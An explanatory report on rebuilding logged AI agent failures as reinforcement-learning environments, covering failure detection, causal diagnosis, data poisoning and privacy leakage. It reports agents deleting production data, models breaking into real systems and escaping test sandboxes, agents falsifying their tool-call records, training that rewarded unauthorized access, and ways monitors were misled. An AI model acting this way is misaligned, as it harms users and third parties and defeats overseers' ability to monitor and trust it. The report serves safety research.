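# Turning Logged AI Failures into Training Environments: Methods and Risks

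## What it means to train on a logged failure

To train on a logged failure, a developer takes the record of something an AI system did wrong, rebuilds the situation as a practice task, and trains a later model on that task by reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The systems involved are large language models, which generate text piece by piece, and especially *agents*, which are language models with tools that let them run commands, edit files or send requests to other software. A *trajectory* is the full record of one run, including its messages, reasoning, tool calls and their results. A *logged failure* is a trajectory, from real use or from a test that touched the real world, in which the model failed at its task or did something it should not have done.

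In an invented example, a customer asks a coding agent to free disk space on a server. The agent looks for large files, finds a folder of old archives, deletes it and reports that the disk now has room. The folder held the customer's only backup. The company that runs the agent has logs of 2 million sessions. It doesn't yet know that 40 of them, or one in 50,000, are true cases of this failure.

Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports a real case of this sort. Jer Crane, the founder of the small software company PocketOS, said that on April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and its backups with a single call to a cloud provider.

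### How reinforcement learning changes a model

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The model uses its weights to assign a probability to every possible next piece of text, then samples from those probabilities, so the same request can lead to quite different attempts. Reinforcement learning (RL) uses that variation. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, describe how a developer gives the model a task and a set of actions it can take, scores its attempts with a *grader*, and uses the scored attempts to update the weights so that successful strategies become more likely. The grader can be a program, such as a set of tests that runs the model's code, or another language model that judges the attempt against written criteria.

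A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares scored attempts at the same task, so nobody has to write out the right answer. Suppose the agent tries the disk task eight times. In two attempts it frees the space without touching the backup and scores 1. In the other six it deletes the backup and scores 0, so the average is 0.25. The simplest form of the algorithm subtracts that average from each score, which gives the good attempts +0.75 and the bad ones −0.25. Training then raises the probability of the text and tool calls in the good attempts and lowers it for the bad ones, in proportion to those numbers. (The full version also rescales the differences by their spread.)

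If all eight attempts score the same, every difference is zero, so the weights do not change. Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that a model solves at least sometimes, such as once in 64 or 128 attempts. One interviewee suggested dropping a task when the success rate reaches about 70%.

Rare failures are hard to train on this way. If the company let its agent practise on ordinary sessions, where one in 50,000 contains a deletion, only about one in 780 groups of 64 attempts would include a deletion, and nearly all the computing time would teach the model nothing about this failure. Training has to start from a situation where the model fails fairly often. A logged failure is a good place to look for one, but a single bad run may have been a rare event. Only a *replay*, which runs a model again from the logged situation, can show how often the failure recurs.

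### What a log supplies and what it lacks

An *RL environment* has three parts: a starting situation, the tools the model may use, and a rule that scores the result. Usage varies. Barber and Denain reserve "environment" for the tools and their surroundings and treat the prompt and grader as a "task". Kang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, a system that builds practice tasks out of failed runs, put everything under the one word, which suits logged failures better because a log supplies some of the parts and lacks others. They write an environment as

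*E* = (*X*, *P*, *R*, *y*)

where *X* is the set of task instances, each of which fixes what the model sees first; *P* is the interaction dynamics, meaning what comes back after each action; *R*(*x*, *τ*) is the reward for trajectory *τ* on task *x*; and *y* is a yes-or-no label for success. The aim of training is a model whose trajectories have the highest expected reward over the tasks in *X*.

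The log of the disk incident supplies a realistic task instance *x*, which includes the customer's request, the earlier conversation, the commands the agent ran and their output. A developer can cut the trajectory just before the deletion and have a new model continue from the part before the cut, called the *prefix*.

The log supplies much less of *P*. *Belayer* (Zhou, Hu et al., 2026), a system for recovering from crashes during RL training, splits the state of an agent's run into the text the model sees, the file system and the running processes. A trajectory log restores only the text. A code repository's version history restores part of the file system but misses untracked files and installed packages. Belayer captures all three together, but it does this during training, in sealed containers, and its guarantee excludes remote services that the agent can write to. A company working from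 customers' sessions usually has no such snapshots, and the backup may well have been on a remote service.

In the logged run, the agent never checked whether another copy of the archives existed, so the log doesn't show whether one did. A better model would check, and someone would have to invent what it finds. Careless invention can undermine the training. In one case that Zhou and colleagues describe, a model treated an out-of-memory error from the infrastructure as part of its task and changed its next action to deal with it.

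The log also has no score, though some records of real problems come with a way to produce one. *GLM-5* (2026) reports over 10,000 training environments built from real software issues and the code changes that people proposed for them, across thousands of code repositories and nine programming languages. Each pair comes with tests that can score a repair. Training on records of real problems therefore already happens on a large scale, but the problems are mostly software faults, and a model's misconduct seldom comes with tests. For the disk incident, somebody has to write the scoring rule. A rule that only checks whether the backup still exists at the end would give full marks to an agent that does nothing. Such errors matter beyond the single task, since Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names environments that a model can cheat as disproportionately large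 contributors to misaligned behaviour.

### Four kinds of failure

The simplest kind of failure is inability, where the model tried to do the right thing and could not. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) lists eight common types of agent error, including misread instructions, guesses where the agent could have looked something up, and actions the environment could not interpret. Kang and colleagues treat such errors as missing capabilities; a customer-service agent, for example, may fail to retrieve the right customer record. They built a practice environment for each capability their model lacked and trained the model in it, which raised its pass rate on a customer-service benchmark by 15.3 points, to 48.2%. However, the failures came from benchmark runs, where the developer controls the whole environment and already has a grader.

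A harmful answer is a different kind of failure, because the model may carry out the request competently when it should have refused. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tracks 20 categories of unwanted behaviour in ChatGPT, including disallowed sexual content.

Some logged failures are successful attacks by outsiders. In a *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file, and an agent that reads them follows them. The software developer Simon Willison distinguishes these attacks from accidents, such as deleting the wrong files, and worries more about the attacks. For training, the important difference is that an attacker, unlike a full disk, adapts when the next model handles the problem better.

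Unsanctioned actions are steps the model takes without being prompted by a harmful request or an attacker. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which a misconfiguration gave Claude models internet access during security tests, and the models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The company blamed its operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning about whether the systems were real, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

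Developers already distinguish some of these categories. OpenAI's safety card for its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, has separate headings for harmful tasks, prompt injection and data-destructive actions.

The deleted backup belongs with the unsanctioned actions, but these can be hard to distinguish from inability. An agent that never considered whether the archives mattered lacks a habit of checking. An agent that noted the risk in its reasoning and deleted them anyway has put the request above the customer's interest, so it needs different practice. The second case resembles another error type in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, in which an agent recognizes several constraints and then violates a core one in favour of a secondary one. The cause may also lie outside the model. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks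 before release* reports that an AI agent wiped the finished edit of a Swedish television season in 2026, and that the broadcaster's investigation attributed the loss to "the human factor". The agent had access to the production server, and the backup system had failed.

### Four uses of the same log

A company that finds the deleted backup in its logs can use that record in several ways, only two of which involve training a model.

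| Use of the log | What the company does in the disk case | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing the product | Requires the customer's confirmation before the agent can delete archives | The software around the model |
| Testing | Has the next model continue from just before the deletion, and counts how often it deletes | The decision to release or hold back the model |
| Fine-tuning on a corrected answer | Writes a run in which the agent asks first, and trains the model to imitate it | The weights, towards one demonstrated run |
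| Building an RL environment | Rebuilds the server, lets the model make many attempts and scores each one | The weights, towards whatever scores well |

Repairing the product is usually the quickest response to a logged failure. After its incidents, Anthropic deployed a classifier (a model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable) that blocks attempts to escape a testing environment before the tool call runs. The classifier doesn't change the tested model, which will still have the same tendencies wherever no such guard exists.

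Testing also leaves the model's weights unchanged. It is useful because, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains, teams without tests catch problems only in production, where fixing one failure creates others. But a test can show that a problem exists without providing a way to train it out, and a good replay test is not evidence that training on the same material works.

The choice between fine-tuning and RL depends largely on which training materials are easy to produce. Fine-tuning needs one good trajectory, while RL needs several attempts that differ in quality and a grader that can distinguish them. Barber and Denain conclude that fine-tuning is more practical when good examples are easy to produce but reliable grading is hard. For the disk task, it is easy to write a good example in which the agent lists the large files and asks which ones it may remove. But a model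 trained on this one run may learn only its wording, or a habit of asking before every command. RL lets the model find its own way to a good result and penalizes the bad routes it takes, provided that the grader detects them.

OpenAI used both RL and a product change to address a failure much like the invented one. Its Codex coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they found edits that a user had made during the task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* safety documentation, the company trained the new model with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits in place. It also added prompting to the product. The training environment was built around the general pattern of the observed failure, and OpenAI does not describe the more ambitious approach of rebuilding individual customers' sessions.

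### Why developers want real failures

The usual alternative to training on logged failures is to invent tasks, which have known weaknesses, at least when used as tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the paper behind OpenAI's announcement, that most pre-release tests cover too little, do not represent real use, and are recognizable as tests. Narrow coverage is the hardest of these to fix by effort alone, because someone has to think of a behaviour before they can write a test for it. For example, one of OpenAI's models began using a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. OpenAI later found that an automated audit of replayed conversations would have caught this "calculator hacking" before release.

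In the same work, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 labelled real traffic as a test 5.4% of the time and replayed traffic 5.1% of the time, against almost 100% for traditional tests. These figures are about testing, so they don't show whether a model that can tell training from real work would learn to be careful only in training, though that is plausible.

Using logged failures can also save money. Barber and Denain heard prices of $200 to $2,000 for a single training task. A company with its own logs already has realistic starting situations, though the rest of the environment still has to be built.

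The objection to all this is that there are few real failures. *a world model for operations* (2026), an essay on automating the upkeep of online services, argues that replaying past incidents would give trustworthy rewards, but too few of them. A well-run service might produce a couple of dozen useful incident reports in a year, while coding models trained on millions of checkable problems. The invented company has only 40 cases, and random sampling will not easily find more. OpenAI puts the limit of its own replay method at behaviours that occur about once in 200,000 messages. If the average session runs to more than four messages, one deletion in 50,000 sessions is already rarer than that. This is a strong objection to training on the 40 sessions as they stand, but a weaker one if each session can serve as the pattern for many different tasks.

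Training on logged failures carries three risks. The model may learn to avoid only the recorded failures and still fail on variants of them. Private details from users' sessions may end up in the trained model, where a stranger could extract them. Training that penalizes visible misconduct may also discourage the model from honestly reporting what it did. The next batch of logs would then contain fewer failures even if the model failed just as often.

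## Finding failures in the logs and working out their causes

The company in the running example cannot address its 40 deleted backups until someone finds them among 2 million sessions. Developers hear about failures from users, staff, outsiders and automated monitors, and each source misses different failures.

### Who notices a failure

Users report damage they can see, and their reports can lead straight to the log. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that people who send feedback to OpenAI can include a conversation ID, which the company uses to find the matching records. But a customer may not notice that a backup is missing until they need it, and some failures please the people they affect. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and the company suspected that changes meant to make better use of user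 feedback had contributed.

Users also don't seem especially good at catching dangerous actions as they happen. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions instead of the user. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier did at least as well as manual review on every measure in Anthropic's tests, which included a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers. Anthropic had an interest in that result, since it was announcing the mode as the new default.

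Staff know what an agent was supposed to do, so they can recognize a failure that looks like success in the log. Anthropic keeps an internal record of its agents' misbehaviour. In one case, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a remote code repository. In another, an agent tried to run migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a live database.

However, staff observations may not reach the people who could act on them. In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team had already seen an agent use an improvised message board and reach the internet in late May. On June 27 a security alert led responders to similar activity, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop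 the test.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, four days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents. Outsiders notice harm to themselves quickly, but they seldom have the agent's log, so they can report what happened but not why. Ezell and colleagues point out that public incident databases have the same gap because they rely on news stories and voluntary submissions.

Automated monitors can read every session, which no group of people could do. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested monitors on a dataset of 10,919 agent transcripts. The monitors looked for reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended, and sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose. The best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the true cases while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. Because failures are uncommon, many of the flagged sessions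 would still be false alarms at that error rate.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose the company has a much better detector, which catches 95% of the true deletions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of other sessions. It finds 38 of the 40 real cases, but it also flags about 2,000 of the remaining 1,999,960 sessions. Under 2% of its roughly 2,040 flags are correct.

In general, if *p* is the share of sessions that contain the failure, *s* the share of true cases that the detector catches, and *f* the share of other sessions that it wrongly flags, then

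share of flags that are right = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When the failure is rare, the share of flags that are correct depends almost entirely on how the false alarm rate *f* compares with the failure rate *p*. For half of its flags to be correct, the company's detector would need a false alarm rate of about one in 50,000, the same as the failure rate. At the 5% false alarm rate from METR's test, the company would get about 100,000 false flags and 32 to 36 real cases.

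Error rates for single actions can also understate how many sessions contain an error. The auto-mode classifier had a false alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls, according to Anthropic figures reproduced by the website gu-log (2026). If an average session contained 20 tool calls and errors were independent, nearly 8% of harmless sessions would contain at least one false alarm.

Searches usually have two stages, in which a quick filter flags possible failures and a more careful reading then checks them. Anthropic's classifier works this way. Its first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary tool calls and missed 6.6% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the share of missed cases to 17%. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. False alarms are disruptive for this classifier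 because it blocks actions while people are working. A company searching old logs for training material can tolerate more of them.

For the disk failure, people could do the second stage by reading the flagged sessions. At ten minutes each, the 2,040 sessions would take about 340 hours. That is a lot of work to find 38 cases, but skipping it would be worse, because the agent would have done nothing wrong in about 98% of the sessions used to build environments. In many of those, perhaps, the customer wanted the files deleted. A model that lost reward for deleting files in those situations would learn to refuse ordinary work.

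If the company read 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged sessions, it would have about a 1% chance of finding either of the two cases the detector missed. It therefore has to estimate its miss rate from failures it already knows about, which may be the easiest to find.

### A search through 481 million transcripts

Anthropic ran into these problems in 2026, when it searched its records for break-ins by its models during security tests. Its first scan covered roughly 141,000 transcripts, all those in which it believed a model could have had internet access. AI agents did the searching and found the three incidents that the company reported in July. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, the company discovered a set that the scan had missed. That set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic attributes the miss to its search method, which it had chosen to disclose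 the incidents quickly.

The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including records from training environments and many tests unrelated to security. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%, for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those in a second stage. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

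The four incidents took place across seven runs, so the second stage had to pick out roughly one transcript in 1.3 million. The first stage made this easier by checking for internet access, because a run that never accessed the internet could not have attacked anyone over it. Few failures leave evidence that is so easy to search for. In the disk case, the company could filter for delete commands, but it would miss an agent that destroyed a backup by overwriting it. Finding the four known incidents again is only a modest check on the search, because Anthropic already knew what such an incident looked like.

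Monitors can also fail in ways that a miss rate does not capture. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the most serious incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. When the researchers left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. METR, by contrast, found that access to the reasoning was key to detecting sandbagging. Reasoning can reveal an intention or supply an excuse, so the two results suggest running a monitor both with and without it.

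OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company has expanded that monitoring since the incident, so this is better evidence that it would catch the same failure again than that it would catch a different one.

### Assigning a cause

The company's 38 sessions show what the agent did but not why. To find the causes, Ezell and colleagues offer a framework modelled on the methods aviation investigators use to trace an accident back through a chain of causes. It distinguishes three kinds of factor. *System factors* come from how the developer built the agent: its training data and feedback, the learning method, the standing instructions it receives (the system prompt) and the code that connects the model to its tools. *Contextual factors* are specific to the occasion, such as an ambiguous request,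 a tool with excessive permissions or a malicious web page. *Cognitive errors* are visible flaws in how the agent handled the task. Ezell and colleagues use this term as an analytic category, without assuming that the agent has a humanlike mind.

Each kind of factor calls for different evidence and a different repair, as the disk case illustrates.

| Kind of factor | Possible cause of the deletion | Evidence that would test it | Repair |
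|---|---|---|---|
| System | Earlier training rewarded freeing disk space by any means | Records of training tasks and rewards | Correct the reward |
| Contextual | The folder's name gave no hint of a backup, and the agent had permission to delete anything | The state of the server before the deletion; the agent's permissions | Label backups and restrict the permissions |
| Cognitive | The agent saw a file list that identified the backup and ignored it | The tool results and the agent's reasoning | Practice tasks that reward checking |

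The three rows can all be true at once. In the framework, cognitive errors are the most immediate cause of harm, but they arise from system and contextual factors. If an agent was careless, the next step is therefore to find out why, and the cause may be a reward that favored carelessness.

Ezell and colleagues divide cognitive errors further into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution. An agent that wrongly deletes a folder containing a backup may have never checked the folder (observation), mistaken the backup for an obsolete copy (understanding), seen the risk and gone ahead (decision-making), or meant to delete a subfolder and typed the wrong path (action execution). Training the agent to ask permission would do little to prevent a mistyped path.

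The evidence needed to choose among such explanations is often missing. Ezell and colleagues analyze EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that outside researchers reported in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. The public record shows that Copilot's filters didn't stop the email, but not whether the model mistook the hidden instructions for the user's own or recognized them as foreign and followed them anyway. Settling this would require the full activity log, including the model's reasoning. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend that developers keep complete logs for an initial period, and for longer when an incident needs investigation, though they acknowledge that this reduces privacy.

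Even a complete record of a model's reasoning can mislead investigators about why it failed. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its models appeared to have attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated, as the models themselves had written. By September, the company had rerun the models from points in the logs with altered evidence and concluded that it had relied too heavily on the models' own explanations, which were shaped by biased reasoning. The causes also differed between models. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was a permitted target, and it attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. Comparing failed runs with successful ones can also narrow down a cause.

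The record of events can also be false. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident. In roughly 7% of them, the agents had falsified some records of their own tool calls, so the transcript showed a different command or result from the real one. All the examples the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler cases. A practice task rebuilt from such a transcript would start from events that never happened.

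Many of those transcripts ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text), so Wijk and colleagues had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents made errors that the investigators took some time to catch, and they often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript they were reading. A company that automates this step should expect some of the causes it identifies to be wrong, and perhaps biased in the failing model's favour.

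### How the cause decides the remedy

The Hugging Face incident shows how much the diagnosis matters. In the test, ExploitGym, agents had to break into target programs by exploiting a specified weakness. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

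Wijk and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion. They report an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, and they found that agents with impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat. Impossible tasks can't be the whole cause, though, because only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched joined the message board. The agents that worked longest were the most likely to take part.

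OpenAI's other explanation is that training had rewarded out-of-bounds behaviour. The company found examples when it reviewed the training of the model that did most of the damage. In one task, the agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the interface offered no way to set it. The agent gained administrator access to the machine, changed the time from there and received a positive score. Another agent, which was supposed to recreate a hidden piece of software, gained access to the original, copied it and also scored well. Such probing became more common over part of one training run. Improvised communication between agents had also earned reward, and OpenAI thinks this made the message board more likely. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research did not examine training, so this explanation rests on OpenAI's own analysis.

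If OpenAI had blamed the incident simply on a willingness to hack, it might have rebuilt the logged situations as practice tasks and kept the original scoring. Every honest attempt at an impossible task scores zero, so only undetected cheating could have earned reward, and training would have made it more likely. A useful version would have to reward the agent for stopping and reporting that it cannot finish.

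OpenAI's planned changes to training address several causes at once:

- **Earlier training data.** The company will add material on the risks of destructive actions and unauthorized access, and filter out machine-written text that could reinforce bad behaviour.
- **Reward.** Models that score attempts for alignment will operate across its RL work, and the company intends to reduce behaviour that exploits weak graders or tools.
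- **Honesty.** Training will encourage models to be more honest about their actions, uncertainty and failures.
- **Outside harm and other agents.** More training data will cover actions that could harm third parties, and new tasks will teach agents to withstand messages that arrive through unverified channels.
- **Thresholds.** Set levels of severity will determine when the company contains a problem at once, corrects it during training or deals with it before the next run.

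These are plans, and OpenAI gives no results for them. OpenAI also doesn't list turning the incident's transcripts into practice tasks. Part of the remedy may not require changing the models' weights. In preliminary tests, the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

Anthropic searched training for the origin of its models' biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in Anthropic's most serious incident, excused reckless or dishonest acts in about 0.025% of its training episodes on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. These episodes were concentrated in computer-use tasks, some of which had no working solution because of flaws in the environment. This resembles OpenAI's finding, but the behaviour became less common as training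 went on, so there is less reason to think reward was driving it.

### Planted failures

False records can come from outsiders as well as from the agents themselves, because anyone with an account can add to the training material of a pipeline that learns from users' sessions. Someone could stage a session in which the agent appears to fail, or rate a good answer as bad, to try to influence how the developer trains the next model.

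Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that ratings alone can do this to small models. Their simulated attacker was an ordinary user who could only write prompts and rate the answers. The attacker wrote prompts that sometimes led the model to make a false statement, and gave a positive rating whenever it did. The researchers then trained a model with 7 billion weights on 2,000 examples, 10% of them from the attacker. The model chose a false claim about an invented animal in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and 65% afterwards.

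Honest feedback diluted the attack surprisingly little. With false financial news, 100 planted examples among 10,000 ordinary ones still led the model to choose the falsehood 73% of the time, against 34% with no planted examples. The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. The usual number of planted examples then had no effect for false facts, and even 5,000 out of 10,000 produced the false facts in only 16% of answers. But insecure code appeared in 60% of open-ended solutions after the standard attack. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact. If so, it would be easier for an attacker to encourage careless deletion than to plant false information.

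In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) also found, on a larger scale, that adding clean data did little to weaken the effect of planted examples. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and planted documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. The researchers also fine-tuned models on examples of complying with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The absolute number of these examples again mattered most, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

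Neither study trained a model by RL in environments rebuilt from logs. This matters because the attacker in both studies influenced which answers the model learned to give, whereas in a rebuilt environment the attacker would supply the situation and the developer would still write the scoring rule. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data weakened the effects, and they did not test whether the effects survive realistic safety training.

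Still, searching for rare failures gives an attacker an advantage that neither study measured. Among the company's 2 million sessions, 250 planted ones would make up only about 0.01%. But if the attacker designed them to resemble cases of deleted backups, the detector would flag most of them along with the 38 real cases, and about six in seven flagged sessions would be planted. Reading the sessions might not reveal which were planted, since each could contain a real deletion that the attacker had provoked. The company would be more likely to find them if it checked how many cases came from the same few accounts, and whether the agent still deleted the files when the attacker's prompts were removed.

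## Keeping users' data out of the trained model

After the company removes any planted sessions, it still has up to 38 records of real customers who lost their backups. In one of them, invented like the rest of the example, Ingrid Solberg looks after the computers of a dialysis clinic on a small island. She tells the agent that the server is full, that nobody can book patients, and that an inspector arrives on Monday. Before deleting the backup, the agent searches for large files. During the search, it opens a configuration file that contains the database password, lists folders named after patients, and reads a script with a contractor's email address in its first line.

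Failure logs are likely to contain more private details than ordinary sessions, because people often turn to an agent, and give it wide access, when something has already gone wrong. Harmful answers often come from conversations about a personal crisis, successful prompt injections tend to involve someone's email or files, and coding failures come with private code and credentials. Many of these details concern people who never used the product, like the clinic's patients.

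A serious failure may also be public knowledge. When Jer Crane described the loss of PocketOS's database, he named his company, the agent and the date, so someone who read the news could recognize the log even with every name removed.

Users' data can leak in three ways. The trained model may reproduce it, a reader may work out who a supposedly anonymous record describes, or staff and contractors may see it while building the environment.

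### What a trained model can recite

Fine-tuning raises the probability of all the text in an example answer, including any passwords. In RL, the model learns from its own attempts, and it reads the logged situation without having to reproduce it. RL should therefore cause less memorization, and most of the evidence supports this.

*Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter et al., 2024) compared fine-tuning with RL on a small Google code model. After fine-tuning on a set of synthetic programs, the model could reproduce 17.6% of them almost word for word. When the researchers instead used the programs to train a reward model, which then scored the code model's attempts during RL, the figure was 0.9%. Some programs contained file paths with made-up personal names. The fine-tuned model reproduced these paths in half of its completions, and the RL-trained model in none.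 The prompts that a model practises on during RL are the closest match to a logged starting situation, and the model memorized fewer than 0.5% of them, even after 70 passes through the data.

In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave a publicly available RL-trained model only the opening of its chat format and let it continue 100,000 times. Some of the outputs repeated questions from its RL training set word for word. RL had also made the model more likely to generate many of the training questions, in some cases raising their probability from about one in 100 billion to one in 100,000. The researchers could not explain the mechanism. Their method requires control over the chat format, which users of closed models normally lack.

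Pappu and colleagues looked for nearly identical text, while Barbero and colleagues also counted passages with the same meaning and estimated that, on fine-tuning data, text matching misses at least nine-tenths of what a model leaks. The right measure depends on the secret. A password with one wrong character is usually harmless, but a paraphrase that mentions an island dialysis clinic that lost its backups could still expose Solberg.

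Other tests suggest that RL leaves more detectable traces in a model's behavior than in its memory of exact text. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, planted random strings in documents but could identify the models trained on those documents little better than chance. They then rewarded a distinctive style of answer whenever a document contained a certain marker, and detected 67% of the models trained on the documents while wrongly flagging 10% of the others. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) found that, after RL, the probability a model assigns to a training problem is a poor indicator of whether the model trained on it. But *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found detectable changes in how models respond to the prompts they were trained on. An outsider might therefore be able to show that a situation was in the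 training set without being able to extract its text.

RL can also bring out private data that a model memorized earlier. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, trained models by RL on 1,052 factual questions that contained no personal data. They then asked the models for the email addresses of 200 employees of Enron, a bankrupt energy company whose emails are public. The largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, recalled 15.5% of the addresses before this training and 37.0% after it. None of the models recovered any of the made-up addresses used as a control, so they were recalling rather than guessing. Their scores on a general knowledge test and their refusal rates changed little, so ordinary checks before release would not have revealed the problem.

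By contrast, Pappu and colleagues found that RL reduced earlier memorization. Only 43% to 47% of the programs that a model had memorized in fine-tuning remained memorized after RL. The studies differ in their models, data and training, so neither result shows what would happen to the company's agent. If the company fine-tunes on raw sessions before RL, though, it should test for leaks after both the first and last stages of training.

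Turning one failure into many tasks may add to the risk. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) found that the passages a model memorized shared much more wording with the rest of the fine-tuning data than comparable passages it did not memorize. If the company made 200 variants of Solberg's session and left the same file path in all of them, it would train the model on that path 200 times.

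However, rare details are not necessarily safe. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on German hospital records in which patients' names appeared only in the input. How often a name appeared explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the researchers could extract it.

### Tracing an anonymous record to a person

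A record can identify someone even if no model ever reproduces it, because a reader can combine details that look harmless separately. Language models have made this cheap. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent with web search on 338 users of the forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their real identities. The agent received a summary of each user's posts, with direct identifiers removed. It correctly named 226 of the users (67%), and 90% of the names it offered were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. These users had never hidden their identities, so they were probably easier to find than most people.

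The partly redacted interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025 are a closer parallel to redacted logs. They include 125 with scientists about their use of AI. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) examined 24 of these and linked six to specific scientific works, which in some cases identified the speaker. Lermen and colleagues tried 33 and judged that their agent had identified nine speakers correctly and two wrongly, though they could not fully verify the matches. Scientists describe their research in public, which makes them easier to trace than the average customer. But *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) also traced redacted conversations between people and AI systems to specific individuals.

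At $1 to $4 each, someone could try to identify the customers in all 38 of the company's sessions for about $40 to $150.

### Exposure to staff and contractors

The people who build an environment may have to read the log more closely than anyone else, because they need to know what was on the server and why the agent deleted it. In the search described earlier, other staff also read roughly 2,000 sessions in which the agent had done nothing wrong.

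Outside firms may also handle users' chats. Google's privacy notice for its Gemini apps, updated in August 2026, allows human review, including by staff of its service providers. According to the legal information site Terms.Law, Google disconnects reviewed chats from the user's account and keeps them for up to three years, even if the user deletes them.

Protecting the trained model better does not prevent this leak if people work from the raw log. The company can restrict access to the log, or have a model inside its own systems rewrite each session before a contractor sees it. The company would still need a few trusted people to compare the rewritten sessions with the originals, since the rewriting model will make mistakes.

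### Consent and exclusion rules

The simplest protection is to leave a record out of the training data. Most consumer services let users opt out of having their conversations used for training, but these opt-outs have exceptions. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* and Google's Gemini notice give the main terms for individual users.

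| Developer | Use of individuals' conversations | What it may still use after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trains on them if the user's settings allow it | Conversations flagged for safety review, and those on which the user gives feedback |
| OpenAI | Trains on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out | Conversations on which the user gives feedback |
| Google | Uses them to improve its AI while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | Chats it uses to protect Google, its users and the public, with help from human reviewers |

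Anthropic's exception for safety flags matters most here. Under its help page, the company may use flagged conversations to improve how it detects violations and enforces its usage policy, which includes training models for its Safeguards team. The privacy policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, also allows use to "advance AI safety research". Training a classifier to recognize dangerous requests would fit either wording. Rebuilding a flagged conversation as an environment for the next general-purpose model might count as safety research, but it goes beyond what the help page describes. Solberg's session would probably not fall under the exception, since she broke no rule and the agent made the mistake.

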